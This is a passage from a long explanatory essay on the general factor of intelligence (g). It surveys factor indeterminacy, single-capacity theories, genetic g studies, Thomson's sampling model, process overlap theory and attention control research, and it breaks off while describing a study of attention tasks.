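*Still just 1 g* (2008), by the same researchers, found similar results in a very different group. The 500 Dutch seamen it studied were close in age and somewhat more alike in ability than the general population, and they took five batteries with few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The g's from these batteries correlated at 0.95 or above, except for correlations with the g from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. That test has only four tasks, all similar pattern-completion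 puzzles, so what they have in common probably includes a knack for that type of puzzle as well as g. Floyd and colleagues (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, also found strong correlations between the g's of six children's tests, in five samples of 83 to 200.

The loadings of individual tests are less stable than g. In a 1987 study that Johnson and colleagues describe, Thorndike inserted the same 17 tests into six different batteries in turn. The tests' loadings in one battery correlated with their loadings in another at between 0.52 and 0.94.

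Broad batteries measure nearly the same g, and Shalizi was wrong to attribute this agreement to luck. But different batteries could also produce matching g's if g merely summed up many separate abilities. If every test draws on a large random selection from one pool of abilities, tests from different batteries will share about as many abilities as tests from the same battery, so the g's will agree almost perfectly. Thomson's account of g, with its thousands of independent abilities, works this way. Shalizi's critic was therefore wrong to argue that, if g were such a summary, batteries with different tests would almost always produce different g's.

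### Why scores do not settle a person's g

Even if every battery had the same g, nobody could calculate a particular person's exact g. In Spearman's model, three tests give three scores but four unknowns, namely g and the three specific parts. Suppose each test has a loading of 0.8 and a woman scores one standard deviation above average on all of them. Her g could be 1.25 if the specific parts were all zero, but it could also be 0 if they were each 1, or 2 if they were each −0.6. Under the model's assumptions, a g of about 1 is the most likely, but her scores do not rule out the other values. Repeating the same tests would average out chance variation in her scores but would still leave four unknowns.

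E. B. Wilson noticed this problem, known as factor indeterminacy, in 1928. It can be large. In the made-up battery of nine tests described earlier, the total score correlates with g at 0.83, so the scores determine about 69 per cent of the variance in people's g and leave 31 per cent undetermined. Keeping the determined part and reversing the sign of the rest gives a second set of values for g that fits the same scores equally well. The two sets correlate at about 0.38 (0.69 minus 0.31), so they would rank many people differently. Adding more kinds of test reduces the indeterminacy, but no finite battery of ordinary tests removes it.

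Shalizi gave indeterminacy less weight than some critics of g have. He reasoned that if factor analysis could show that a general cause exists, researchers would have good reason to look for a better way to measure it. But indeterminacy does undermine the claim that g gives us the exact, objective definition of intelligence that Spearman had hoped for.

### A cause of the scores or an index of them

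The question of whether g is a reflective or a formative variable underlies these disputes. A reflective variable causes the measurements used to find it, as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer. A formative variable is made by combining measurements. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, for example, is calculated from share prices and does not cause them.

*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas et al., 2014) argues that if abilities correlate because they help one another develop, g is an index like the Dow Jones. The title refers to the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 definition of intelligence, which students usually learn to regard as silly. Van der Maas and colleagues think the definition is correct for an index, because an index consists of whatever its makers include.

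If g is a cause, any test that depends on it can be used to measure it, and adding more such tests will improve the measurement. Researchers may also hope to find it in the brain. If g is an index, no set of tests is uniquely right, and the best set is the one that best predicts what we want to know, such as how someone will do at school or work. The index could even include how many books a person owns. Looking for a gene for g would then be as fruitless as looking for a gene for health, though particular abilities that contribute to the index, such as working memory, might still have identifiable mechanisms.

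The agreement between test batteries doesn't establish that they measure a single cause. Tests of a single cause should be interchangeable, but indexes can also agree. For example, two stock market indexes made up of different companies usually rise and fall together, because the companies trade with one another and many of the same events affect them.

A common cause might also be something other than a general capacity. Shalizi imagines that intelligence tests draw on only three skills (verbal, spatial and problem-solving), which depend on separate parts of the brain and different genes. Practising one would not improve the others. Poor nutrition, illness and stress in childhood would still harm all three, and children with good schooling in one would tend to have good schooling in the others. The three skills would therefore correlate, and factor analysis would produce a general factor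 above them. That factor would reflect the quality of people's upbringing rather than a single mental ability.

Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, suggest that there are two g's, a formative one that arises from knowledge tests and a reflective one that causes performance on reasoning tests. They are trying to explain why fluid reasoning is the broad ability most closely related to g, even though the individual tests with the highest loadings tend to be those of vocabulary and knowledge. In the 2004 study, for example, the three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while a modified form of Raven's matrices had a loading of 0.67. The proposal is speculative, and Sarraf and colleagues describe the signs of the formative g in their genetic data as weak.

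### Differences between people and properties of a person

Suppose that g is a cause after all. On the view of Borsboom and colleagues, it still might not be a quantity that each person has in their head. (They did think that researchers who use latent variable models have to regard the latent variable as real, since otherwise it is hard to justify using the models.)

Suppose a man called John has intelligence two standard deviations below average and a 0.70 probability of correctly answering "2 + 2". This could mean that John himself would get it right 70 per cent of the time. It could also mean that 70 per cent of people at John's level always get it right and the rest never do, in which case 0.70 describes the group and John may be someone who never gets it right. Scores from many people who each took the test once would look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher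 would have to ask John the question many times and somehow wipe his memory after each attempt.

Researchers usually assume that a model that fits differences between people also fits each person. Borsboom and colleagues point out that the rest of the model does not support this extra assumption. A single factor could describe how a group's test scores vary even though one person might do well mainly because of a good memory and another because she reasons quickly. If Weinberger is right that a latent cause has to act within people, anyone who calls g a cause needs to explain how it acts within each person.

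The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry concludes that g cannot directly measure anything a person would have on their own, because a g score only compares people with one another. A working memory test, by contrast, can show how many items a person can hold, and someone who can hold six holds twice as many as someone who can hold three. In *g as bridge model* (2021), Curry also thinks that g is a poor measure of what people ordinarily mean by "smart", partly because people in different cultures admire different kinds of problem-solving.

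Curry nevertheless thinks that g is worth studying, as a model of how the everyday idea of intelligence relates to the workings of the mind. The model leaves out kinds of cleverness that the relevant mental mechanisms don't produce, and details of those mechanisms that don't affect how clever someone seems. This is a plausible reason to keep calculating g even if nobody has a general capacity. It is no reason to expect that changing one of a person's abilities would change the others, because g, on this view, relates two descriptions of a mind and is not a mechanism within it.

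Serpico, who helped to distinguish psychometric from neurocognitive g, goes further and questions whether intelligence is a single kind of thing. Chemists treat gold as a kind because all gold has the same atomic structure, so what they learn from one piece holds for every other. Serpico doubts that general intelligence has a similar shared basis across people, and thinks psychologists don't need to treat it as a kind. If he is right, two people may have the same IQ for different reasons, just as two people may be in equally poor health because one has a weak heart and the other has failing kidneys. What improves one person's score may then do nothing for the other's.

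## The theory that one capacity produces the general factor

The simplest explanation of g is that people differ in one property of the brain or mind that affects how well they do every mental task. Someone with more of it does better on every test, though the advantage varies from test to test, so the scores correlate. Supporters of this theory are realists about g, because they believe that the general capacity exists and that g is an estimate of how much of it each person has.

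The theory turns Spearman's equation into a claim about causes. In the Scottish sample, the loadings on g were 0.70 for block design and 0.48 for symbol matching. If a drug raised people's capacity by one standard deviation, then on a scale like that of IQ they should gain about 10 points on block design and about 7 on symbol matching. Vocabulary has a higher loading than either, but vocabulary scores would take years to rise by the predicted amount because people would still have to learn the words.

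No such drug exists, but researchers can use genes and brain measurements for a weaker version of the same test. Anything that affects test scores only through the capacity should affect each score in proportion to its loading on the general factor. Supporters of the theory also need to identify the capacity, and they have proposed several candidates.

### Mental energy and mental speed

Spearman suggested that this capacity was mental energy, a theory he set out most fully in 1927. He thought the whole brain shared one supply of energy, which many separate "engines" drew on for different tasks. Someone with plenty of energy but a poor spatial engine would do well at most things and worse at jigsaws. The theory gives both parts of the equation a physical meaning, since g is the energy and the specific parts are the engines.

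Spearman did not know what mental energy was, and left it to physiologists to find out. Until they did, he could measure it only through g, so explaining a high g by a large supply of mental energy was nearly circular. In 1988 Richard Haier and colleagues measured how much glucose the brains of eight men used while they worked on Raven's matrices, and the men who solved more problems used less. This counts against the most literal version of the theory, in which high scorers simply have more fuel to burn, though eight men are too few to prove much.

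Jensen proposed that the capacity was the speed or efficiency of the brain's basic operations. Speed could help even on untimed tests, because what we hold in mind soon fades. Someone multiplying 27 by 4 in her head might work out that 20 × 4 is 80, then have to remember the 80 while working out 7 × 4. If the second step takes too long, she forgets the 80 and has to start again. A small difference in speed could therefore decide whether she finishes a long chain of reasoning. Jensen also hoped that researchers could one day measure g in units of time, which have a true zero, unlike IQ scores.

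The best evidence for his view comes from tasks that need almost no knowledge or reasoning. In 2001 Deary, Der and Ford reported on the reaction times of 900 Scots in their mid-fifties. The time people took to press a button when a signal appeared correlated at −0.31 with their scores on an intelligence test. (The correlation is negative because people with higher scores tended to respond faster.) When they had to choose between four buttons, the correlation was −0.49, so reaction times and test scores shared about a quarter of their variance.

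A quick response takes attention as well as speed, though. Larson and Alderton found in 1990 that navy recruits' slowest responses predicted their intelligence better than their fastest ones did. If the important difference were how fast people's brains can work, the fastest responses should predict intelligence at least as well. The slowest responses may come from moments when a recruit's mind wandered, and people who can keep their minds on a dull task have an advantage in most tests. Reaction times also rise with age and illness, either of which could impair several separate abilities at once.

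### Plasticity and working memory

Garlick (2002), in *Understanding the Nature of the General Factor of Intelligence*, began with an apparent conflict between g and neuroscience. Different abilities seem to depend on different connections in the brain, which develop in response to experience, so it is hard to see why someone with good connections for arithmetic should also have good ones for vocabulary. Garlick proposed that people differ in neural plasticity, the brain's ability to adapt its connections to the environment. A child whose brain adapts readily will learn more from arithmetic lessons and from listening to adults talk, so she will end up better at both arithmetic and vocabulary.

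The idea that this capacity is plasticity is attractive because it explains how abilities could correlate across people while depending on different parts of the brain. Plasticity would limit how well a child can learn anything, but once she has learned to read and count, the two skills could work independently. The idea is hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure a living person's overall plasticity. The brain also has several forms of plasticity that work over different lengths of time, and someone whose brain adapts quickly in one of these ways may not adapt quickly in the others.

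Working memory is a candidate that is easier to measure. It is the ability to keep information in mind while using it, as in repeating a string of digits backwards, and many psychologists think its core is control over attention. In a hard matrix problem, one rule might govern the shapes, another their shading and a third their number. A person who can keep only two of these rules in mind will struggle however well she understands each one. The same limit would affect her when she followed a long sentence or planned a route, so working memory could be the shared resource that produces the general factor.

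Estimates of how closely working memory is related to g differ considerably. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle pooled 86 samples in 2005 and put the correlation at 0.48 after correcting for measurement error. Kane, Hambrick and Conway replied that year with a reanalysis of 14 data sets and found a typical correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning. These correlations correspond to 23 and 52 per cent shared variance. Even the higher figure is too low for working memory to be the whole of g.

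Working memory may itself consist of several processes. Repeating digits backwards requires a person to store the digits, reorder them and ignore distractions, and people may differ in each of these for separate reasons. If so, a theory that explains g by working memory explains it by several processes that many tests require, rather than by a single capacity. Process overlap theory starts from this idea.

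### Brain size and brain networks

In large studies, people with bigger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Cox and colleagues (2019) used scans from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British adults, and found a correlation of 0.276 between total brain volume and g, after allowing for age and sex. At least 7,000 people had both a scan and all four tests, so the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance.

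The correlation between brain volume and g is weak, however. The two share less than 8 per cent of their variance, and among people with brains of equal size, IQs would still have a standard deviation of about 14.4, compared with 15 in the whole population. The correlation also has several possible explanations. A bigger brain might have more of a single general resource, or it might have slightly more tissue in each of many specialised areas, as a bigger house tends to have both a bigger kitchen and a bigger bathroom. Good nutrition in childhood could also produce the correlation by helping both brain growth and schoolwork.

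Other researchers have looked for the capacity in particular parts of the brain. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 imaging studies and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory. On their account, sensory areas process what a person sees or hears, and areas in the parietal lobes (towards the top and back of the head) then combine and interpret it. Frontal areas test possible solutions, and a region called the anterior cingulate helps select one response and suppress the others. People would differ in intelligence because these areas, and the nerve fibres between them, work better in some brains than others.

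The British neuroscientist John Duncan proposes a more specific function for a similar set of frontal and parietal areas. He calls them the multiple-demand system because they become more active during difficult tasks of many kinds. In his view, they break a problem into smaller steps and direct attention to whatever the current step requires. This would explain why tests that make people manipulate information tend to have high g loadings, since they involve more steps to organise.

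Duncan's multiple-demand system is probably the most convincing candidate for a shared resource, but finding that everyone uses the same areas for hard tasks does not explain why people differ. The thousand identical copies in the imaginary town would all use this system too, but they have no g. Researchers also have to show that differences in the system cause differences in scores. A network with several stages, like Jung and Haier's, can work badly for several reasons.

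Some neuroscientists think that even these networks are too narrow. Lab Manager's *New Test of ‘Network Neuroscience Theory’ Outperforms Other Theories* describes a study by Evan Anderson, Aron Barbey and others that compared five theories of where g comes from. The researchers tested the problem-solving of 297 undergraduates and tried to predict their general intelligence from patterns of connection in their brains. Network neuroscience theory, which Anderson and Barbey had themselves proposed, did best. It attributes g to the organisation of the whole brain. Independent researchers should repeat the comparison, preferably with a more varied group. If the result holds, it could count against a single capacity as easily as for one, because the organisation of the whole brain may cover many separate features.

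### Genes shared across tests

Early searches for genes behind g were unsuccessful. Science News' *Essence of g* describes a study of 51 children in which a variant of a gene on chromosome 6 was more common in those with high IQs than in those with average IQs. The difference disappeared when the same scientists studied more than 200 children. Researchers now examine variants across the whole genome in samples more than a thousand times as large, which lets them ask whether different tests share genetic influences.

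de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, did this with seven tests from UK Biobank, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. They estimated the genetic correlation between each pair of tests, which is high if the variants that go with better scores on one test also go with better scores on the other. All 21 genetic correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary correlations between scores. The researchers then fitted one factor to the genetic correlations, which they called genetic g. On average it accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variance in a test, but the share differed enormously from one test to another:

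| Test | What people do | Share of genetic variance due to genetic g |
|---|---|---|
| Trail making | Touch numbers and letters alternately, each in order | 95% |
| Tower | Work out how many moves would rearrange hoops on pegs | 73% |
| Symbol digit | Match symbols to numbers against the clock | 69% |
| Matrices | Complete a pattern | 68% |
| Verbal-numerical reasoning | Solve short word and number problems | 51% |
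| Pairs matching | Remember where matching cards are | 42% |
| Reaction time | Press a button when two cards match | 9% |

The bottom row is a problem for Jensen's theory that speed produces g. The reaction-time test comes closest in the battery to measuring pure speed, yet it is the least related to genetic g. It had only four scored responses, but the resulting random error weakens ordinary correlations without necessarily weakening genetic ones. Trail making is also timed, and genetic g accounts for nearly all of its genetic variance. Unlike the reaction-time test, it requires people to keep track of two sequences and switch between them, so control of attention looks like a better candidate than raw speed for the capacity that produces g.

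De la Fuente and colleagues also checked whether individual places in the genome affect the tests in proportion to their loadings, as the single-capacity theory predicts. Of the 30 places they linked to genetic g, three clearly failed the check. One was in APOE, a gene that influences the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The variant there was related to most of the tests about as strongly as their loadings suggest, but it had no detectable relation to verbal-numerical reasoning. Older people in UK Biobank did about as well as younger ones on that test, so the variant probably affects how minds age. The second had its largest association with reaction time, and the third was related to reasoning and planning but hardly at all to speed or memory.

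The other 27 passed, which is the best genetic evidence for a single capacity, but it is not strong evidence. Each variant has a tiny effect, so a moderate departure from the predicted pattern could go unnoticed even in a sample this large. A variant could also affect every test in the predicted proportions without acting through a single capacity. Suppose a furniture maker uses the same brand of screw in all its desks, beds and bookcases. If one year's screws are weak, everything it sells that year will wobble, and the pieces with the most screws will wobble most. But tightening the screws in a desk does nothing for a bed, because each piece has its own screws. Similarly, a gene that affects nerve cells throughout the brain could influence many abilities that otherwise have little to do with one another.

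Genetic g may combine many such influences, including some on how nerve cells grow and others on how they signal. De la Fuente and colleagues state that they cannot determine from their findings why abilities correlate, and that genetic correlations could also arise if abilities help one another develop or draw on overlapping sets of processes. They also found a genetic correlation of only 0.20 between genetic g and brain volume, so most of the variants' effect on g comes about in ways other than making brains bigger. Everyone in the analysis was of European ancestry and lived in Britain, and the pattern may differ in other populations.

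More recent work has focused more on the genetic variance that genetic g does not explain. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, combined the same seven tests with five tests of reading and language, which other researchers had given mainly to children. One factor accounted for 47 per cent of the genetic variance in the 12 tests, and the rest was specific to individual tests. On average, the genetic variants they measured accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in scores on a test, and for 13 per cent after they statistically removed genetic g.

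The single factor also fitted these data poorly, as Procopio and colleagues acknowledge. The tests' loadings averaged 0.66, so a single factor predicts a genetic correlation of roughly 0.44 between any two of them. The observed average was 0.84 among the language tests and 0.59 among the UK Biobank tests, but only 0.32 between the two groups. Part of the gap may come from comparing children with older adults. We would also expect a gap if verbal ability had genetic influences of its own, just as verbal tests share more than g in ordinary factor analysis.

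The most surprising result from Procopio and colleagues was that some genetic correlations became strongly negative after g was removed. The correlation between trail making and verbal-numerical reasoning fell from 0.75 to −0.62. They suggest that, apart from g, many variants affect such pairs of tests in opposite directions. That would count against the view that genes affect intelligence mainly by making the whole mind better or worse. But subtracting what tests share always lowers the remaining correlations. The loadings of these two tests on g (0.84 and 0.92) predict a correlation of 0.77, very close to the observed one, and by the usual formula removing g should leave only about −0.1. The much larger drop may be partly due to how the method constructs the corrected scores.

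Realists have sometimes argued that g must be the basic biological part of intelligence because it is the most heritable, while narrower abilities depend more on experience. The evidence for this is mixed. A pooled analysis described by PsyPost found that specific abilities are on average 56 per cent heritable, slightly more than general intelligence, and that reading and writing, quantitative knowledge and processing speed are above 60 per cent. Scores on specific abilities partly reflect g, so this does not show that these abilities have separate genes, but it makes it hard to treat them as what experience adds to an inherited general capacity.

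### Detterman's objection

The American psychologist Douglas Detterman identified a weakness that all these candidates share before most of this evidence existed. Detterman (1982), in *Does “g” Exist?*, argued that something like g will inevitably appear in any complex system whose parts are interrelated. It may be a useful index of how efficiently the system works, but it does not explain how it works. He thought psychologists should look for a set of independent variables to explain that.

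A general factor can help predict performance without identifying its cause, as railways illustrate. Some railways run nearly all their trains on time and others are late on every line, so punctuality on one line correlates with punctuality on the railway's other lines. A researcher could calculate a general punctuality factor and use it to help predict whether tomorrow's train will be late, but she could not use it to work out what to repair. The cause might be old signals in one country and a shortage of drivers in another, and because the lines share stations and track, a fault on one soon delays the others.

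Detterman also rejected three reasons for appealing to a single general variable: that it is simpler, that it turns up everywhere, and that it can be reduced to biology. The railway example supports him. One punctuality score is simpler than a list of faults, applies to every line, and would surely correlate with physical measurements such as the age of the track, but none of this makes it the cause of the delays. Similarly, a correlation between g and brain volume or a set of genes shows that g has physical causes, but not that it has a single cause.

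Detterman did not deny that general intelligence was real. According to *Detterman* (2011), a summary of his position on a psychology blog, he saw it as a property of a system of several independent abilities, roughly an average of how well they work. Twenty years after his original article, Detterman (2002) compared g to gravity. He argued that both are well defined by measurement, so the lack of a good explanation for g is no reason to reject it as a scientific concept. He admitted that psychologists had "only vague ideas about how to explain it".

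The comparison with gravity is a fair defence of measuring g, but it makes the theory of a single capacity look stronger than it is. Newton could not explain gravity either, but he could calculate how the pull between two bodies would change if one were heavier. Nobody can yet say what to change in a brain to raise g by a given amount. On the other hand, Detterman went too far in calling a general factor inevitable. The parts of a system can also work against each other, as speed and accuracy do when a typist hurries, and a system dominated by such trade-offs could produce negative correlations. The positive correlations among human abilities therefore still need explaining, and a single capacity remains one possible explanation.

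### What a single capacity would do to a mind

If the theory is true, general intelligence causally constrains a person's abilities as well as predicting them. Abilities would improve together in childhood as the capacity grew, and decline together if age or illness reduced it.

How tightly the capacity would tie abilities together at other times depends on what it is. Speed and plasticity would be qualities found throughout the brain, like the quality of the furniture maker's screws, so practising chess could improve the connections used for chess without changing the others. Working memory or the multiple-demand system would be a part that different abilities share, like the heart and lungs of the woman who runs, cycles and rows. Two demanding tasks done at once would also compete for it.

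A capacity used in every test would not necessarily set a ceiling on scores. Spearman's equation adds g to a specific part, so a large enough specific part can make up for any shortage of g. If a woman's g is two standard deviations below average and a test has a g loading of 0.70, the equation predicts that she will score 1.4 standard deviations below average on that test. About one in 40 people with her g would still score above average on it.

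The theory implies a ceiling on a mind's abilities only if the capacity is a bottleneck, as a runner's heart is when it limits how far she can run. In that case, training any one ability would help only up to the limit the capacity sets, and no specific talent could make up for a lack of that capacity.

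## Theories in which the general factor has many causes

Test scores can correlate even if no single capacity underlies them. Tests may draw on overlapping sets of small mental elements, most tests may need the same few processes for controlling attention, or abilities may help one another grow. Any of these would produce a general factor, but they differ in how changing one part of a mind would affect the rest.

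### Thomson's overlapping samples

Thomson supposed that the mind contains a very large number of small, independent elements, which he called bonds. They might be connections between nerve cells, or individual habits and pieces of knowledge. Each mental test draws on a sample of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of how well each bond in the sample works. Two tests correlate because their samples share some bonds, and no bond has to be in every sample.

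How strongly two tests correlate depends on how large their samples are. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, a vocabulary test uses a random 36 per cent of them, and a jigsaw test uses a random 49 per cent. Vocabulary then uses 360 bonds and the jigsaw 490. About 49 per cent of the vocabulary bonds, or 176, will happen to be jigsaw bonds too. If each bond has a variance of 1, the two scores have variances of 360 and 490. Their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 176, because only the shared bonds contribute to it. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

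176 / √(360 × 490) = 0.42

For any fractions p and q, the total number of bonds cancels out and the correlation is √(pq), or √p × √q. This matches Spearman's model, in which the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Here vocabulary has a loading of √0.36, or 0.6, and the jigsaw has a loading of √0.49, or 0.7. Tetrads are therefore about zero, and factor analysis produces a general factor even though none of the bonds is general.

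In this model, a test's loading on g is also its correlation with the sum of all 1,000 bonds, so g is in effect an estimate of how good someone's bonds are on average. Two people with the same g may be weak in quite different bonds.

In 2009 David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn revived the theory and compared it with the theory of a single capacity. They concluded that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two" (quoted in Kovacs and Conway, *Process Overlap Theory*, 2016). This conclusion applies to correlations between test scores. Other evidence, such as the effects of training or injury, might still distinguish the theories.

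### A general factor from 2,766 unrelated abilities

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests, the same number as in the Wechsler adult scale, and a pool of 500 abilities that the tests could share. For each test, he drew two random numbers between 1 and 500 to set how many abilities it took from the pool and how many were unique to it. The model had 2,766 abilities in all. He gave 1,000 simulated people a random level of each ability, independent of all the others, and calculated their score on each test by adding up their levels of the abilities it used, plus a little noise.

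In one run, a single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, the same share as g in the Scottish Wechsler sample. Only three of the 500 pooled abilities were used in all 11 tests. The average share over 1,000 repeats was lower, at 29 per cent.

Thomson's reasoning also predicts the individual loadings quite well. A test's loading should be close to its correlation with the sum of the 500 pooled abilities, which is the number of pooled abilities it uses divided by √(all the abilities it uses × 500). Five of Shalizi's tests compare as follows:

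| Abilities from the pool | Abilities of its own | Predicted loading | Loading found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 478 | 28 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 462 | 150 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 479 | 403 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 154 | 78 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 229 | 473 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The tests with 478 and 479 pooled abilities have different loadings because one of them also has 403 abilities of its own, which reduce the proportion it shares with the other tests.

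Shalizi added that this kind of g would look heritable, because if genes accounted for half the differences between people in each separate ability, they would also account for about half the differences in g.

He admitted that his simulated g was too clean. A single factor fitted his 11 tests easily, but it fits real batteries badly because they also have group factors. A supporter of sampling can fix this by supposing that verbal tests draw mostly on one part of the pool and spatial tests on another. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because anyone free to choose the overlaps can match almost any table of positive correlations.

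### Narrow tests, brain damage and transfer

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises several objections to sampling raised by Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck. Some tests with very narrow content have high loadings, although a narrow test ought to use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and backwards look like similar tasks but correlate only modestly, while searching a display and searching one's memory look unrelated but correlate highly.

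These cases are less damaging than they seem, because a task that looks simple may use many bonds. But nobody can count bonds, and if the only evidence that a test uses many of them is its high loading, then the bonds do not explain the loading.

Brain damage is a more serious problem, because an injury can ruin someone's spatial ability and leave their verbal ability almost untouched, or the reverse. If every test used bonds scattered at random through the brain, an injury that destroyed 100 of the 1,000 bonds would remove about 36 of the vocabulary bonds and 49 of the jigsaw bonds, and every other ability would suffer in much the same way. Bonds for similar tasks must therefore lie close together, at least in part.

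Kovacs and Conway use the same evidence against a single capacity. They argue that if a person solves vocabulary and mental rotation problems with one general ability, an injury should not impair performance on only one of them. A defender of the single capacity can reply that the injury damaged a specific part that rotation requires in addition to the general ability. Both sides can therefore account for the evidence by adding something to the simplest version of their theory. Jensen's position was closer to sampling than his objections suggest. According to van der Maas and colleagues, he used rather similar arguments when he discussed whether g reflects a single process.

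On Thomson's theory, training one ability improves another only if it strengthens bonds that both use. Suppose practice strengthened all 360 vocabulary bonds equally, enough to raise someone's vocabulary score by one standard deviation. Their jigsaw score would rise by 0.42 of a standard deviation, because 176 of those bonds are also jigsaw bonds. But if practice strengthened only the 184 bonds that the jigsaw does not use, the jigsaw score would not change, whereas raising a single capacity used in both tests would always raise both scores.

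In this kind of theory, g also would not set a ceiling on any ability. A person's score on a task is the sum of the bonds it uses, so strong bonds make up for weak ones. Someone whose bonds are poor on average could still excel at a task that happened to use her good ones. Such exceptions are more likely when a task uses fewer bonds.

### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway kept Thomson's idea that tests overlap in the processes they use, but they named those processes and did not simply add them up. They argue that most tests draw on executive processes, which control attention. These include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing a tempting but wrong answer. Other processes are specific to a domain, such as language or space, and only tests in that domain need them. No single process has to be involved in every test.

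Kovacs and Conway give the example of a number series that begins 2, 4, 8. Most people immediately think of 16, but the possible answers are 9, 12, 14 and 20. To get the item right, a person has to drop the idea of doubling and look for another rule, such as that the gaps between numbers grow by two, which gives 14. The arithmetic is trivial, so the difficulty is in letting go of 16. The same skill helps in a matrix puzzle when the first rule that comes to mind is wrong. Test publishers class the first item as numerical and the second as figural, but Kovacs and Conway think the two kinds of test correlate because both make people inhibit an obvious response.

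They express the theory as a formula for the probability, P, that a person answers an item correctly:

P = ∏ₗ [e^(Sₗ) / (1 + e^(Sₗ))], where Sₗ = Σₘ aₗ(θₗₘ − bₗ)

Each domain that the item draws on has its own sum, S. In that sum, θ is the person's level on one process in the domain, b is how difficult the item is in that domain, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Because processes within a domain are added, someone who is slow to switch between rules can make up for it by being good at ignoring distractions. The fraction turns each sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The symbol ∏ means that these probabilities are multiplied, so the person must succeed in every domain to get the item right.

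Suppose a reading question needs one executive process and one verbal process, with a = 1 and b = 0 for both. A level of 2 gives an 88 per cent chance that a process succeeds, and a level of −2 gives a 12 per cent chance. A woman with a verbal level of 2 and an executive level of −2 therefore has a chance of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10 per cent, of answering correctly. Even a perfect command of language could not raise her chance above 12 per cent, because the formula multiplies the two chances. If it also added levels across domains, her strength would cancel out her weakness and she would have an even chance.

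The formula also predicts that g will be stronger among people who score low. Raising someone's executive level from −2 to −1 raises their chance of meeting a test's executive demands from 12 to 27 per cent, which more than doubles their chance of success on every test that needs the process. Raising it from 2 to 3 raises the chance only from 88 to 95 per cent. In a group with weak executive processes, small differences in those processes therefore raise or lower scores on many tests together. When the processes are strong, nearly everyone meets the executive demands, so scores differ mostly because of particular skills. Many studies, but not all, have reported a weaker g among high scorers.

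A process can be essential without contributing to g, like the memory system shared by the thousand copies. A process affects the correlations only if some people fail because of it. Kovacs and Conway give the example of colour vision. People need it to solve a matrix puzzle with triangles in three colours, but it does not help explain who does well unless some of them see colours poorly.

### What happens when attention lapses

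John Duncan and colleagues found failures of this kind in an experiment where people watched two side-by-side streams of letters and digits and read aloud only the letters in one of them. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right-hand stream from then on, and a minus sign meant they should watch the left. Some people repeatedly ignored the sign. Duncan reported in 1995 that this "goal neglect" was almost universal among people scoring more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test, and hardly ever occurred among those scoring above average.

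They had understood the task. They could repeat the instructions correctly before and after it, and they did as well as anyone else when the experimenters pointed out their errors after each trial. Later experiments found that more complicated instructions led to more neglect, even if the extra instructions did not make the task itself more demanding. Making the streams harder to monitor did not increase neglect. The difficulty seems to be keeping a set of rules active while doing something else, which many tests require.

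Results from memory tests also support the theory. Remembering a list of words is a fairly specific skill. In the reading span test, people read sentences aloud and afterwards recall the last word of each, so they have to remember the words while attending to something else. Tests of this kind correlate with one another across verbal and spatial content much more than plain memory tests do, and they predict reasoning better. In 2019 Kovacs, Dylan Molenaar and Conway reported that correlations between such tests are weaker among more able people, as the theory predicts, and that this effect is smaller for plain memory tests.

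The evidence that executive processes matter is stronger than the evidence that there are several of them. A 2000 study by Akira Miyake and colleagues separated three (switching between tasks, updating what is in memory, and inhibiting a habitual response), but other studies have failed to find the same three. Kovacs and Conway point out that people's scores on different executive tasks often correlate weakly, which suggests that no single process lies behind them all.

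Poor measurement could also make the correlations weak. Many of these tasks use the difference between two reaction times, for example how much longer someone takes to name the direction of an arrow when the arrows around it point the other way. *Attention control and process overlap theory* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2022) explains why such scores are unreliable. If each reaction time has a reliability of 0.90 and the two correlate at 0.80, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.50, so half of its variance is error. In a study of 220 undergraduates that the paper cites, nine attention tasks had an average reliability below 0.60, and most of their correlations with one another were below 0.20. Correcting a correlation of 0.20 for that much error raises it only to about 0.33. Measurement error therefore explains part of the weakness of the correlations, but probably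 not all.

### Attention control as the common ingredient

Burgoyne and colleagues work with Randall Engle, whose laboratory has long argued that attention control underlies much of intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues think attention control has two main functions, maintenance and disengagement. Someone reading a novel in a park uses maintenance to keep the plot in mind while people talk nearby. If she starts following their conversation, she uses disengagement to drop it and return to the page. Someone solving a matrix puzzle has to keep in mind the rules she has worked out and abandon the ones that have failed.

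The laboratory developed tasks to measure attention control better, without relying on differences between reaction times. In one, the time allowed for each response shrinks when a person does well and grows when they make mistakes. Their score is the time limit at which they can maintain a set level of accuracy. Burgoyne and colleagues analysed results from 399 people aged 18 to 35, who took four attention tasks, three tests of working memory, three of reasoning, and three of telling sounds apart by pitch, loudness or duration.

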